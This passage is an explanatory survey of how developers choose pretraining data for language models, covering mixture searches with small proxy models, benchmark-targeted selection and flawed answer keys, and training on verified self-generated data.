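The reference model helps separate text that a model could learn to predict with more training from text that would stay unpredictable however long it trained. For example, a list of random numbers has a high loss for both models, so its excess loss is close to zero and its weight doesn't grow.

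Xie and colleagues tested this method on the Pile with models of 280 million parameters. The share of general web pages (Pile-CC) rose from 11 to 61 per cent, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average across five tasks than one trained on the Pile's default proportions. It matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The search used 8 per cent as much compute as training the large model.

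The new model also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from the most predictable sources and gains little from extra examples from the least predictable ones, while training on the sources in between improves its predictions for every source.

The result depended on the size of the proxy, though. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, the biggest increase went to OpenWebText rather than Pile-CC. Excess loss also can't distinguish text that is too difficult for the small models from noise. If a model with 280 million parameters can't learn anything from research mathematics, the reference and the proxy will both predict it badly, and the gap between them will be as small as it is for random numbers. This may partly explain ArXiv's decline, although the paper doesn't test it.

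RegMix, a later method, follows the three steps above. It trained 512 proxy models, each on a billion tokens from a different mixture of 17 Pile sources. It then fitted a regression to the results, used the regression to predict the scores of a large pool of simulated mixtures, and picked the best. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) reanalyses RegMix's public results.

Mixing laws are similar but assume a particular formula for the relationship between proportions and loss. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the predicted loss on test i is

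c_i + exp(A_i · p),

where p is the list of proportions, c_i is a floor that no mixture can get below, and A_i contains one fitted number for each group. The two curves in the prose and code example have this form.

DoReMi gives more weight to whatever the proxy still has to learn, whereas regression gives more weight to whatever raises the scores on chosen tests. The two can end up in much the same place. On another dataset, a second round of DoReMi produced a model about as good as one whose mixture other researchers had tuned on the test tasks themselves. But regression can also reveal how groups work together. Mao and Du add a term for each pair of sources:

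predicted loss = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j,

where x_i is the share of source i. A negative β_ij means that two sources do better together than their separate effects would suggest. Several sources that looked weak on their own became useful in combination with web text. Someone who judged the sources one by one, even an expert in all 17, could easily miss this.

### How developers run the search now

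Chen and colleagues developed Olmix while building Olmo 3, a family of open language models from AI2. To find out how small a proxy model can be, they trained proxies and models with 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked in each group. The rank correlation with the larger models was 0.90 for proxies with 30 million parameters, about 0.89 for those with 15 million, and 0.73 for those with 1 million.

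RegMix reported good results with proxy models of 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found from its code that the proxies had closer to 15 million. The embedding layer (the table that converts tokens into numbers) may account for the difference, because Mao and Du describe the proxies as having 1 million parameters outside it.

The number of trial models needed grows in proportion to the number of data groups. For m groups, Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) trial runs. A thousand of their 30-million-parameter runs take slightly less compute than training one of their 1-billion-parameter models.

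The rule gives 603 runs for Marin's 200 topic and quality groups, and the team ran just over 1,000. Held explains that they fitted a regression to predict benchmark performance from the sampling weights and used it to guide the final weights.

One of Chen and colleagues' findings is a warning for anyone who runs such a search. The mixture with the very best predicted score did not produce the best real model. The fitted function has errors, and a search for its lowest point tends to find a place where the errors make a mixture look better than it is. This is Goodhart's law again. They got better results by minimising

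predicted loss + λ × D(p, p₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the mixture p is from the natural proportions p₀, in which each group's share matches its size. The best value of λ they tried was 0.05, the stronger of two penalties.

Developers also keep adding, splitting and revising datasets, and each change makes the old mixture outdated. Olmix keeps the relative proportions of the unchanged groups fixed and searches only over the rest. Over five updates that ended with 64 groups, this took 74 per cent fewer proxy runs than searching from scratch each time and achieved 95 per cent as much improvement over natural proportions. A model trained on a mixture from a slightly more thorough version matched the final performance of one trained on natural proportions in a third as many steps.

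*RegMix-D* (2026) plans a mixture that changes during training, using the proxies' whole loss curves instead of only their final results. With 128 proxies, it did better on average than RegMix with 512. It did better still when it also used the large model's own losses at each change in the mixture.

Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The training loss chart in Dial (2026), *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, marks an update to the data mixture and a later second phase. Early in the run, Hall (2026) reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that training was in line with the team's predictions. That is reassuring about the run as a whole, but it doesn't show that the mixture was the best one. Testing that would require training a second model of the same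 size on a different mixture.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the choice of mixture relies on two extrapolations, one from the mixtures tested on proxy models to an untested mixture, and one from small models to a large model. The extrapolation to a large model is harder to check.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of this approach in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The corpora included well-known collections and versions with different filters, sources and degrees of deduplication. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. Comparing models with 150 million parameters predicted the better corpus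 in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from models of several sizes, and none was more accurate for the same compute than ranking models of one size. Extrapolation requires training several models per corpus, and errors in the fitted curves evidently cancelled out the benefit. Results for the largest models varied by as much as 2 percentage points (one standard deviation) between runs on the same data, so choosing the wrong corpus does little harm when two are nearly equal.

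A more serious objection is that Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus, as most such studies do to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this is the wrong comparison, because a developer will tune the settings of the large run to the chosen data. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original was better at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one.

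A simplified account of one training step explains how this can happen. A step with learning rate η lowers the loss on the test text by roughly

ηa − η²b,

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the test text and b is the penalty for overshooting when the loss curves. Suppose dataset A has a = 3 and b = 20, and dataset B has a = 2 and b = 5 (invented numbers). At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by about 0.020. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so the ranking flips.

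Wang and colleagues address this by training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the second term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one. In the main comparison, the rank correlation between proxies and larger models was below 0.75 at standard rates and above 0.92 at low ones. They also proved a version of the result for a simplified type of network.

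The larger models had at most 1 billion parameters and never saw the same text twice, so the remedy remains untested for repeated data. The remedy also changes what the proxy measures. The term a is the same comparison of gradients that influence methods use, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as how similar the training text is to the test text for the network. That seems adequate for ranking ordinary corpora, but it could be misleading for material that teaches something unlike anything in the tests.

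Even with perfect settings, the best mixture may depend on the size of the model. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, treat training as dividing a limited capacity among different kinds of content. Their formula for the loss of a model of size M on a mixture r is

L(r, M) = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i),

where s_i is the share of content type i that the mixture provides and the other letters are fitted constants. If every β_i is the same, and every α_i too, M multiplies all the terms equally, so the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. If they differ, the best mixture shifts.

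For instance, take two kinds of content with equal K and α = 0.5, and let β be 0.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Setting the slope to zero gives

s₁/s₂ = M^((0.25 − 0.10)/1.5) = M^0.1.

At M = 1, the best split is even. For a model 1,000 times larger, the first kind should get two thirds of the data. As models grow, the best mixture shifts towards content on which bigger models still have much to gain.

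Li and colleagues observed this when they trained small, medium and large models on mathematics and general knowledge. Moving from the small model to the medium one accounted for about 42 per cent of the total improvement in mathematics but only 23 per cent in knowledge. Their formula therefore gives knowledge a larger share of the mixture as models grow, and mathematics and code smaller shares.

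They fitted the formula on models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active per token) and tested it on a model with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). They did this for mid-training, a later stage of training that uses more carefully chosen data.

| How the mixture was chosen | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Best of many human-designed mixtures, tried at full size | 0.496 |
| Search on small models, ignoring size | 0.514 |
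| Mixing law fitted without this interaction | 0.519 |
| Li and colleagues' formula | 0.532 |

A search that ignored size therefore achieved half of the improvement over the human-designed mixture, and taking size into account added about the same amount.

This is compatible with Olmix's correlation of 0.90. A correlation across many mixtures mostly reflects how well proxies separate good mixtures from bad ones, and a proxy can do that well while slightly misplacing the optimum. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*. As they searched more extensively with a 70-million-parameter model, the chosen mixture kept improving for that model, but the results for a 12-billion-parameter model rose and fell. The order in which the small model needed to practise different skills transferred better. When they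 kept the overall proportions but dropped the order, most of the benefit disappeared. Their training runs were tiny, averaging less than a million tokens, and aimed to bring every skill up to a minimum level, so these findings may not apply to ordinary pretraining.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) explains why more small runs can't settle which mixture is best for a large model. Proxy experiments are good at establishing cause and effect, because the researcher changes only the data, and enough runs will average out the noise. But only experiments with larger models can show whether the effect is the same for the model the developer cares about (external validity). A few trials at an intermediate size are therefore more useful than many extra trials at the smallest size, at least once the small ones have ruled out the poor mixtures.

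### Agents that run the loop themselves

People still decide how to divide the data and what to try next. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI coding agents can take over those decisions. Its benchmark, Curation-Bench, gives an agent a pool of data and a training and testing procedure that the agent can't change. The agent inspects the data, writes a program that selects some of it, gets the resulting scores, and revises the program. A check blocks data that contains test answers.

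In the main task, the agent had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 questions and answers about images, for training a model with 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 28.8 on eight benchmarks without this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Random selections of 10,000 averaged 31.9. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 33.7 after ten attempts, which is 59 per cent of the full gain:

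(33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8) = 0.59.

This is about as good as a random selection of 100,000 examples. It also matches LESS, the influence method, which scored 33.6 using about the same compute.

The comparison with 31.9 somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent's score is the best of ten attempts on the same benchmarks that guided its search. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, so 1.2 points is a fairer estimate of the advantage than 1.8. Whether such gains hold on other tests depends on the target set, which the next section discusses.

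The agent achieved this mostly through small adjustments. In one session, its first attempt balanced the sources and scored 33.06. Nearly all its later attempts changed how many examples came from each source, and the tenth, which took more from two collections of visual questions, scored 33.74. Scores from separate random selections typically differ by about 0.3, so part of the gain may be luck. Kang and colleagues also tried giving the agent a list of other strategies and, separately, a set of research paper summaries. In both cases it mentioned more ideas but still mostly adjusted proportions.

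Requiring the agent to adapt a published method at every attempt made a bigger difference. The best session scored 34.9, higher than the score from a random selection of 200,000 examples. In that session, the agent switched from adjusting sources to ranking individual examples, keeping those the model found hard but dropping the very hardest, which were probably noise. However, these sessions averaged only 34.0, and a different rule, requiring evidence for each change, lowered the average to 32.9. The agents ran on models from the first half of 2026, and agents running on later models may search more widely without such rules.

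### What the search cannot detect

A mixture search can show that a group of data is useful even when nobody can read it. If a developer had a large collection of machine-written proofs that no mathematician could follow, training small models on mixtures containing 0, 2 and 5 per cent proofs would show whether the proofs helped with other problems. The search could also show that the proofs help only when combined with textbooks.

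The search can't find value inside a group, because every document in the group gets the same weight. Suppose a group has 100 billion tokens, of which 1 billion are excellent and the rest teach nothing. Each excellent token brings 99 useless ones with it, so the search will give the group a small share, even though the developer would gain from repeating the excellent part several times. Dividing the group would solve this only if the developer could tell the two parts apart. Trying a million arbitrary subdivisions would take more than three million proxy runs by Olmix's rule. Marin's quality bands are one way to divide a topic. The search can correct a mistaken belief that a whole band is useless, but it can't find a good document that the classifier put in the wrong band.

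Skills that small models never show are a harder problem. If every proxy scores 25 per cent on a test with four options per question, whatever its mixture, the regression cannot show which data teaches the skill. The search will also reduce the share of data that would teach the skill to a large model, because that data displaces easier material that the proxies could use. König and colleagues note that, by definition, nobody can study such a skill with models below the size at which it appears.

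A small model can seem to lack a skill that it has begun to learn. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting how often it answers correctly. This probability can rise long before the model gets anything right. On five benchmarks, including two coding tests, they used it to predict which of two corpora would produce the better large model. They were right more than 80 per cent of the time, using 0.01 per cent of the large model's compute. Results on other tests, such as SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, were hard to predict at every model size they tried.

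For skills that leave no such trace, the developer needs bigger trials. Li and colleagues found that their formula predicted best when they concentrated trials at the smallest and largest sizes they could run. Olmix's penalty for departing from the natural proportions also gives some protection, because it keeps every group's share above zero. The developer can also take a partly trained large model and briefly continue training it on the difficult material. König and colleagues warn that this measures something slightly different from including the material from the start, because a model may learn and forget differently late in training. But it does test the material on a model that might be able to learn from it.

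## The target set that every method relies on

A quality classifier learns from a reference set, an influence score measures a change in loss on a target set, and a mixture search compares benchmark scores. Developers who use these methods don't have to judge the training data themselves, but only because someone has already judged a much smaller collection. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used more than 14,000 benchmark questions to rank a pool of 24 trillion tokens in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, about one question for every 1.7 billion tokens. People can check 14,000 questions carefully, but a mistake in one of them affects far more text than a mistake about a single web page would.

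Mizrahi and colleagues argue that every selection method has a target, even if its developers never name one. For example, researchers chose the reference set behind DCLM-Baseline by comparing candidate sets on their benchmark results. In OPUS, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues pick target documents by how closely they match the benchmarks' validation questions. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* notes that researchers often use the same reference set to select the data and to measure how well the selection worked. A flaw in the set then affects both steps, so the measurement won't reveal it.

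### Better results, or the same results sooner

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, ask what selection can achieve once the target is fixed. Let E_α(w) be the target loss of a model trained on an amount α of data under a policy w, which can be a set of mixture proportions or a rule for keeping examples. The baseline policy w₀ does no selecting: it gives every source an equal share, or keeps every example. As α grows without limit, the loss approaches an endpoint, E_∞(w). The paper defines two benefits:

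- advancement: E_∞(w) < E_∞(w₀)
- acceleration: α_w(ε) < α_w₀(ε), where α_w(ε) is the smallest amount of data with which policy w reaches a loss of ε.

A policy can provide both. Advancement lasts however long training continues, whereas a pure acceleration disappears once the baseline catches up.

The main result is that advancement requires a difference between the baseline's training data and the target, and that some available policy must be able to reduce it. The proof is short. With unlimited data, baseline training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise the average loss on its data. If the target has the same distribution, θ₀ also minimises the target loss L, so

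L(θ₀) ≤ L(θ_w)

for the model θ_w that any other policy produces.

Wang and colleagues solve a simple case to show how a difference between the training and target rules creates room for improvement. A straight boundary divides the training examples into yes and no, and the target uses another boundary at an angle φ to the first. The two rules disagree on a fraction φ/π of examples, so a model that learns the training rule perfectly has that error rate on the target. If the selector drops examples whose labels conflict with the target rule, the remaining examples fit both rules, and the model places its boundary midway between the two, which halves the error. At an angle of 36 degrees, the error falls from 20 to 10 per cent, which no amount of unfiltered data would achieve. But this filtering requires knowing the target rule, and a developer whose material is beyond every available expert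 doesn't know it.

The paper also offers a way to look for a difference before paying for selection. The developer trains one baseline model and compares its loss on the target with its loss on the data it trained on. Some text is inherently harder to predict, so the developer subtracts the same comparison for a reference model that hasn't seen the training data. With a single target group, this gives

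Δ = |(L_target − L_train) for the baseline − (L_target − L_train) for the reference|.

If the baseline's losses are 2.5 and 2.1 (a gap of 0.4) and the reference model's are 2.9 and 2.8 (a gap of 0.1), then Δ = |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.3. These numbers are invented. With several groups, the method weights each loss by the group's share and adds up the absolute differences.

Wang and colleagues tested this with seven text sources and models of 160 million parameters. They compared equal shares of each source with five methods for optimising the mixture, including RegMix, and ran everything five times. They reported results as perplexity, where lower is better.

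| Setting | Δ | Equal shares | Five optimised mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target weights the sources equally, as the baseline does | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 |
| Same target, but small sources run out and repeat | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 |
| Target is a source missing from the training data | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 |

In the first setting, RegMix was 3.5 points ahead partway through training, but the lead was gone by the end. Four of the five methods finished within 0.1 of equal shares, and the fifth did slightly worse. In the last setting, the target was Common Crawl, and the methods could compensate by using more of C4, a related web collection. The pattern was the same for models with 1.1 billion parameters.

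A second experiment varied only the target. The selectors chose 60 per cent of 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages for further training of a small model. When the target was more pages from the same collection (Δ = 0.016), the best selector's model averaged 17.5 per cent on eight mathematics and science tests, compared with 17.2 for training on all the pages. When the target was a blend of mathematics problems with worked solutions (Δ = 0.158), the models trained on data from the two selectors that used the target averaged 27.1 and 31.3.

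Because the eight tests were the same both times, the results show the danger of taking the target as given. A developer who wanted a model that solves problems, but used web pages as the target, would have seen a Δ near zero and concluded that selection was pointless. That conclusion would be wrong about solving problems, even though it holds for predicting web pages. Changing the target improved the best selector's result by almost 14 points, whereas the two selectors differed by about 4.

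The theorem also assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the true minimum. The mixture runs had 40,000 steps of eight 2,048-token passages, or about 0.66 billion tokens, which is too little to show where even a small model would converge. The gains in the last two rows of the table may therefore shrink with more training, though the paper's runs showed no sign of this when the target source was missing. Because it assumes unlimited data, the theorem does not cover cases where small sources run out.

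Δ has limits too. The paper treats Δ as evidence of a real mismatch if it is more than three standard deviations above its average in runs without a mismatch. In the mixture experiments that standard deviation was about 0.001, so a Δ of 0.08 would have passed when the average was 0.076. The test can show that a mismatch exists, but not that it is worth correcting. A Δ near zero also doesn't prove that there is no mismatch, because very different texts can have similar losses. And a developer with a fixed budget may need only acceleration.

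### Selecting data to match the benchmarks

If benchmarks guide selection anyway, developers can use them openly. Mizrahi and colleagues' method, BETR, ranks a sample of 10 million documents by similarity to each benchmark question. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so it only has to be very close to one question to score well. A small classifier learns to recognise the top tenth and scores the rest of the pool. The researchers used the benchmarks' training questions as the target and kept the test questions for evaluation. Using the test questions as the target instead made almost no difference (62.4 against 62.3 on average), so leaked answers don't explain the results.

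On the ten standard tests it used as targets, BETR matched DCLM-Baseline's filter with 55 per cent of the compute. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 66.5 on these tests with BETR, 64.8 with DCLM-Baseline's filter and 63.3 with no filter. On 39 other tests, the BETR model averaged 44.2 and the DCLM-Baseline model 46.3. The researchers describe this gain on the target tests and loss on the others as a case of Goodhart's law.

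The trade-off is sharper when the target is a single test. The next table covers shorter training runs and three of the ten tests: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description), MMLU (academic knowledge) and TriviaQA.

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
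| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

A model trained on data chosen for HellaSwag did little better on MMLU than the 25 per cent it would get by guessing. Someone who looked only at its HellaSwag score would think the selection had gone very well.

A broad target offers some protection. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected data for the 39 other tests, the model averaged 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above DCLM-Baseline's filter, and 46.4 on the 39. Results on the ten didn't improve as the number of target tests rose from one to five, but improved reliably as more were added. This is encouraging for ordinary skills, but it doesn't show that a broad set of existing benchmarks would favour data for a skill that none of them tests.

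The experiments also give little support to the idea that good filters choose the same documents. DCLM-Baseline's filter and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 tests agreed on only 32 per cent of their top documents, yet led to nearly identical average scores. How a method matches text to the target may matter less than the target itself. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares texts using a model's internal activity instead of embeddings, and outperformed BETR by 1 per cent on average. Larger models also seem to need less targeting. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that the best share of data to keep rises from 3 per cent at 1e20 operations to 30 per cent at 1e23.

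### Answer keys at the edge of expertise

A target for advanced material needs difficult questions with correct answers, and even experts struggle to write them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe each question as having a known, unambiguous solution that is easy to verify. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the exam's makers kept it difficult by rejecting any question that leading models answered correctly.

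That rule raises the share of faulty questions, because a model will rarely match an official answer that is wrong. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions and 5 per cent have wrong official answers. If models solve 80 per cent of the sound questions and never match a wrong answer, 1,900 sound questions and all 500 faulty ones remain. The faulty share has risen from 5 to 21 per cent, and human reviewers have to find those questions. HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

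FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research tools, used AI analysis and human experts to compare HLE's chemistry and biology answers with published research, and judged about 29 per cent of them wrong or misleading. HLE's makers later did their own check and arrived at 18 per cent. They had also removed errors that the public reported, in a clean-up that Scale AI carried out in April 2025.

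The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, several strong models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and experts settled on the final versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

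Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, so three quarters is too high an estimate of how much of the exam was wrong. The score changes give a better one. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 points overall and by 38.04 points on those with a corrected question or answer. Unchanged questions contribute nothing to the rise, so the corrected ones must make up about 9.95/38.04, or 26 per cent, of the text-only questions. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure. It may be slightly too high, since the auditors used agreement among models as evidence and could have replaced a correct answer with a mistake that the models share.

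One disputed question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the larger model would accept a token if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because hardware routines round differently. The auditors changed it to always, as the theory implies. The original author evidently knew the subject well, but gave the engineering answer to a question whose wording suggested it was about theory.

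Mathematics test sets have similar flaws, although their answers ought to be easier to settle. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after human review, the June update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems and left 338 in the set.

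HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model checks whether each response matches the official answer, so a correct response is still marked wrong if the official answer is mistaken. Among the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, about two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Leaving these questions out makes the target more accurate, but it then covers fewer of the questions that experts cannot settle.

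### How a wrong answer steers selection

The damage depends on how the selector uses the answers. If it compares trained models by accuracy, random errors mostly add noise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula. If a judge marks a correct answer as right with probability s and an incorrect one as right with probability a, a model whose true accuracy is θ has a measured accuracy of

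r = sθ + a(1 − θ).

The measured difference between two models is therefore (s − a) times the true difference. With s = 0.8 and a = 0.05, a lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, but the better model still scores higher. The errors in HLE seem to have had much the same effect, since correcting them raised scores without changing the order of the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' main results.

But s and a may differ between the models. Suppose a misconception has put 20 wrong answers in the answer key of a 100-question target. A model trained on dataset A gets 70 questions right, but the key is wrong on 14 of those, so it scores 56. Dataset B contains the same misconception. A model trained on it gets 52 of the 80 sound questions right and repeats the key's wrong answer on 12 of the other 20, so it scores 64. The selector picks B, although that model answers at most 60 questions correctly.

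Influence scores depend on loss rather than accuracy, and there even random errors can mislead. Take a group of questions whose true answer is yes, of which the key wrongly marks a fraction e as no. If the model gives yes a probability of q, the average slope of the loss, with respect to the number the model converts into that probability, is

q − (1 − e).

Examples that make the model more confident in the truth lower the target loss while q is below 1 − e, and raise it once q is above that point. With e = 0.2, further evidence for the right answers would count as harmful for a model that is already 85 per cent confident in them. So the same faulty target can be useful for a weak model and harmful for a strong one.

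Methods based on resemblance are the least sensitive to wrong answers. Correcting an answer changes only a few words of a target example, so BETR would probably select mostly the same documents either way.

### Targets that rely less on experts

Later events can settle questions that nobody could answer at the time. A developer can train models on text from before a certain date and ask them for the probabilities of events after it. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is π, the expected score is

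(p − π)² + π(1 − π),

which is lowest when p = π. Nobody has to judge the reasoning behind a forecast, since a model can't expect to do better than by giving the true probability.

This method can show that forecasts are good on average, but only over many events. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 beats a forecast of 60 by an expected 0.01, but the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected lead reaches two standard errors only after roughly 340 independent events, and many events aren't independent. A forecast can also be right for bad reasons, and the method leaves out any question without a clear and fairly prompt outcome. Accurate dates also matter a great deal, because a misdated page that gives away the result would look extremely valuable to a selector.

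Experiments have some of the same advantages. If a laboratory has measured how strongly 500 new compounds bind to a protein and hasn't published the results, a developer can test which training data helps a model predict them. The measurements validate predictions for similar compounds under similar conditions, but not the model's explanation, because a superficial pattern may predict just as well within a narrow family of compounds. Experts still have to design the experiment and rule out faulty measurements, but they don't need to know the answer in advance. Proof checkers and test suites play a similar role in mathematics and programming.

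Withheld text is the cheapest option, since developers can use the writing of people they trust without checking each claim. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains what the loss on such text measures. If a model has learned its training distribution perfectly, then

loss = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ training),

where H is the inherent unpredictability of the reference text and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the training data. H doesn't depend on the selection, so a lower loss certifies that the training data is closer to the reference text. That includes its style and its errors. If respected authors share a mistake, a model that has learned the mistake will predict their writing better than one that hasn't.

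Easier problems have more reliable answers, but they can stand in for harder ones only if the same data helps with both. Mizrahi and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Data selected to match ARC-Easy led to a score of 49.8 on the harder ARC-Challenge, close to the 51.4 from targeting ARC-Challenge itself. Data selected to match PIQA, a test of physical common sense, led to 41.8. Even targeting computer-generated mathematics exercises raised the average on the ten standard tests to 60.4, from 56.0 without filtering. Targeting ArXiv papers lowered it to 52.6. However, these tests are all far below research level.

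Another limitation of very easy problems is that strong models already solve most of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people could answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one attempt, which leaves little room to compare training sets. They averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across related versions of a question, so consistency would be a more useful target. But 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and data that helps models count mugs may not improve their algebraic geometry.

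To test how well easy problems guide data selection for harder ones, developers can sort problems with reliable answers into several levels of difficulty. They would select data using only the easiest level, then measure the improvement at each harder level. If the improvement shrinks steadily as the problems get harder, they have little reason to expect any benefit on problems too hard to have reliable answers.

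## Self-generated data and the checks that filter it

The methods described so far select from existing data. A developer can also have a model write new training data and keep only what passes a check. This is most useful where people have written little worth selecting. The model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the next version of the model trains on the accepted ones and generates the next batch.

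A model can learn from its own output because its attempts vary in quality. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If the verifier accepts only correct solutions, all the new training data is correct, although nine in ten of the model's attempts were wrong.

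*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes some early methods of this kind. In STaR (2022), a model writes step-by-step reasoning for questions with known answers. STaR discards the reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, fine-tunes the original model on the rest, and repeats. ReST (2023) needs no known answers and instead ranks the outputs with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences.

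These methods tend to fill the training set with easy problems. If the model attempts each problem 20 times, it produces about 18 correct solutions to a problem it solves 90 per cent of the time, but only about one to a problem it solves 5 per cent of the time. A check on the final answer also lets through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

### Training on unfiltered output

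Without a verifier, training on self-generated data can lead to model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on the unfiltered output of the one before, the output drifts away from the original data and becomes less varied. Rare content is especially likely to be lost. If a phrase appears in one document in a thousand, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and the next model then can't learn it.

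Later work found that keeping the real data limits the decline. Suppose a model only has to estimate an average from n numbers with variance σ². The error of its first estimate has variance σ²/n. If it generates n new numbers around that estimate and the next model trains only on those, the next model adds another σ²/n. After k generations the total is kσ²/n, which grows without limit. Now suppose each generation trains on all the data so far, including the real numbers. The kth batch is only 1/k of the data, so its contribution shrinks to σ²/(nk²), and the total is

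(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which stays below 1.65σ²/n. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that accumulating data in this way keeps errors bounded. It doesn't make synthetic data harmless, though. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* cites a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a small share of it can make a model worse.

In this example, no later estimate is better than the first, because the generated numbers contain no new information about the true average. The loop can improve only with outside information, which a verifier can supply.

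### What it means to pass a check

| Verifier | What passing establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The argument proves the formal statement | The formal statement may not match what people meant |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs | Other inputs, or the expected outputs themselves |
| Agreement among samples | The model gives this answer more often than any other | Any mistake the model usually makes |
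| Model judge | Another model, or the same one, rates the text as good | Errors the judge can't detect |

A program that should return the absolute value of a number but returns the number unchanged will pass every test with a positive input. Adding a test with a negative input would expose this error, but drawing more samples doesn't help with a mistake that the model usually makes. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the wrong one 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among nine attempts will be wrong 73 per cent of the time, so training on the vote makes the mistake more common. Model judges have the same problem when they tend to make the same mistakes as the generator. They may also rate answers in their own style more highly, which a later section covers.

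### When a model writes its own answer key

Running code shows only what a program does, so the check still depends on someone deciding what the program should do. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested how much this matters in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". For example, three numbers in the list 3, 5, 7, 9 are at most 7, but the misreading gives a count of two.

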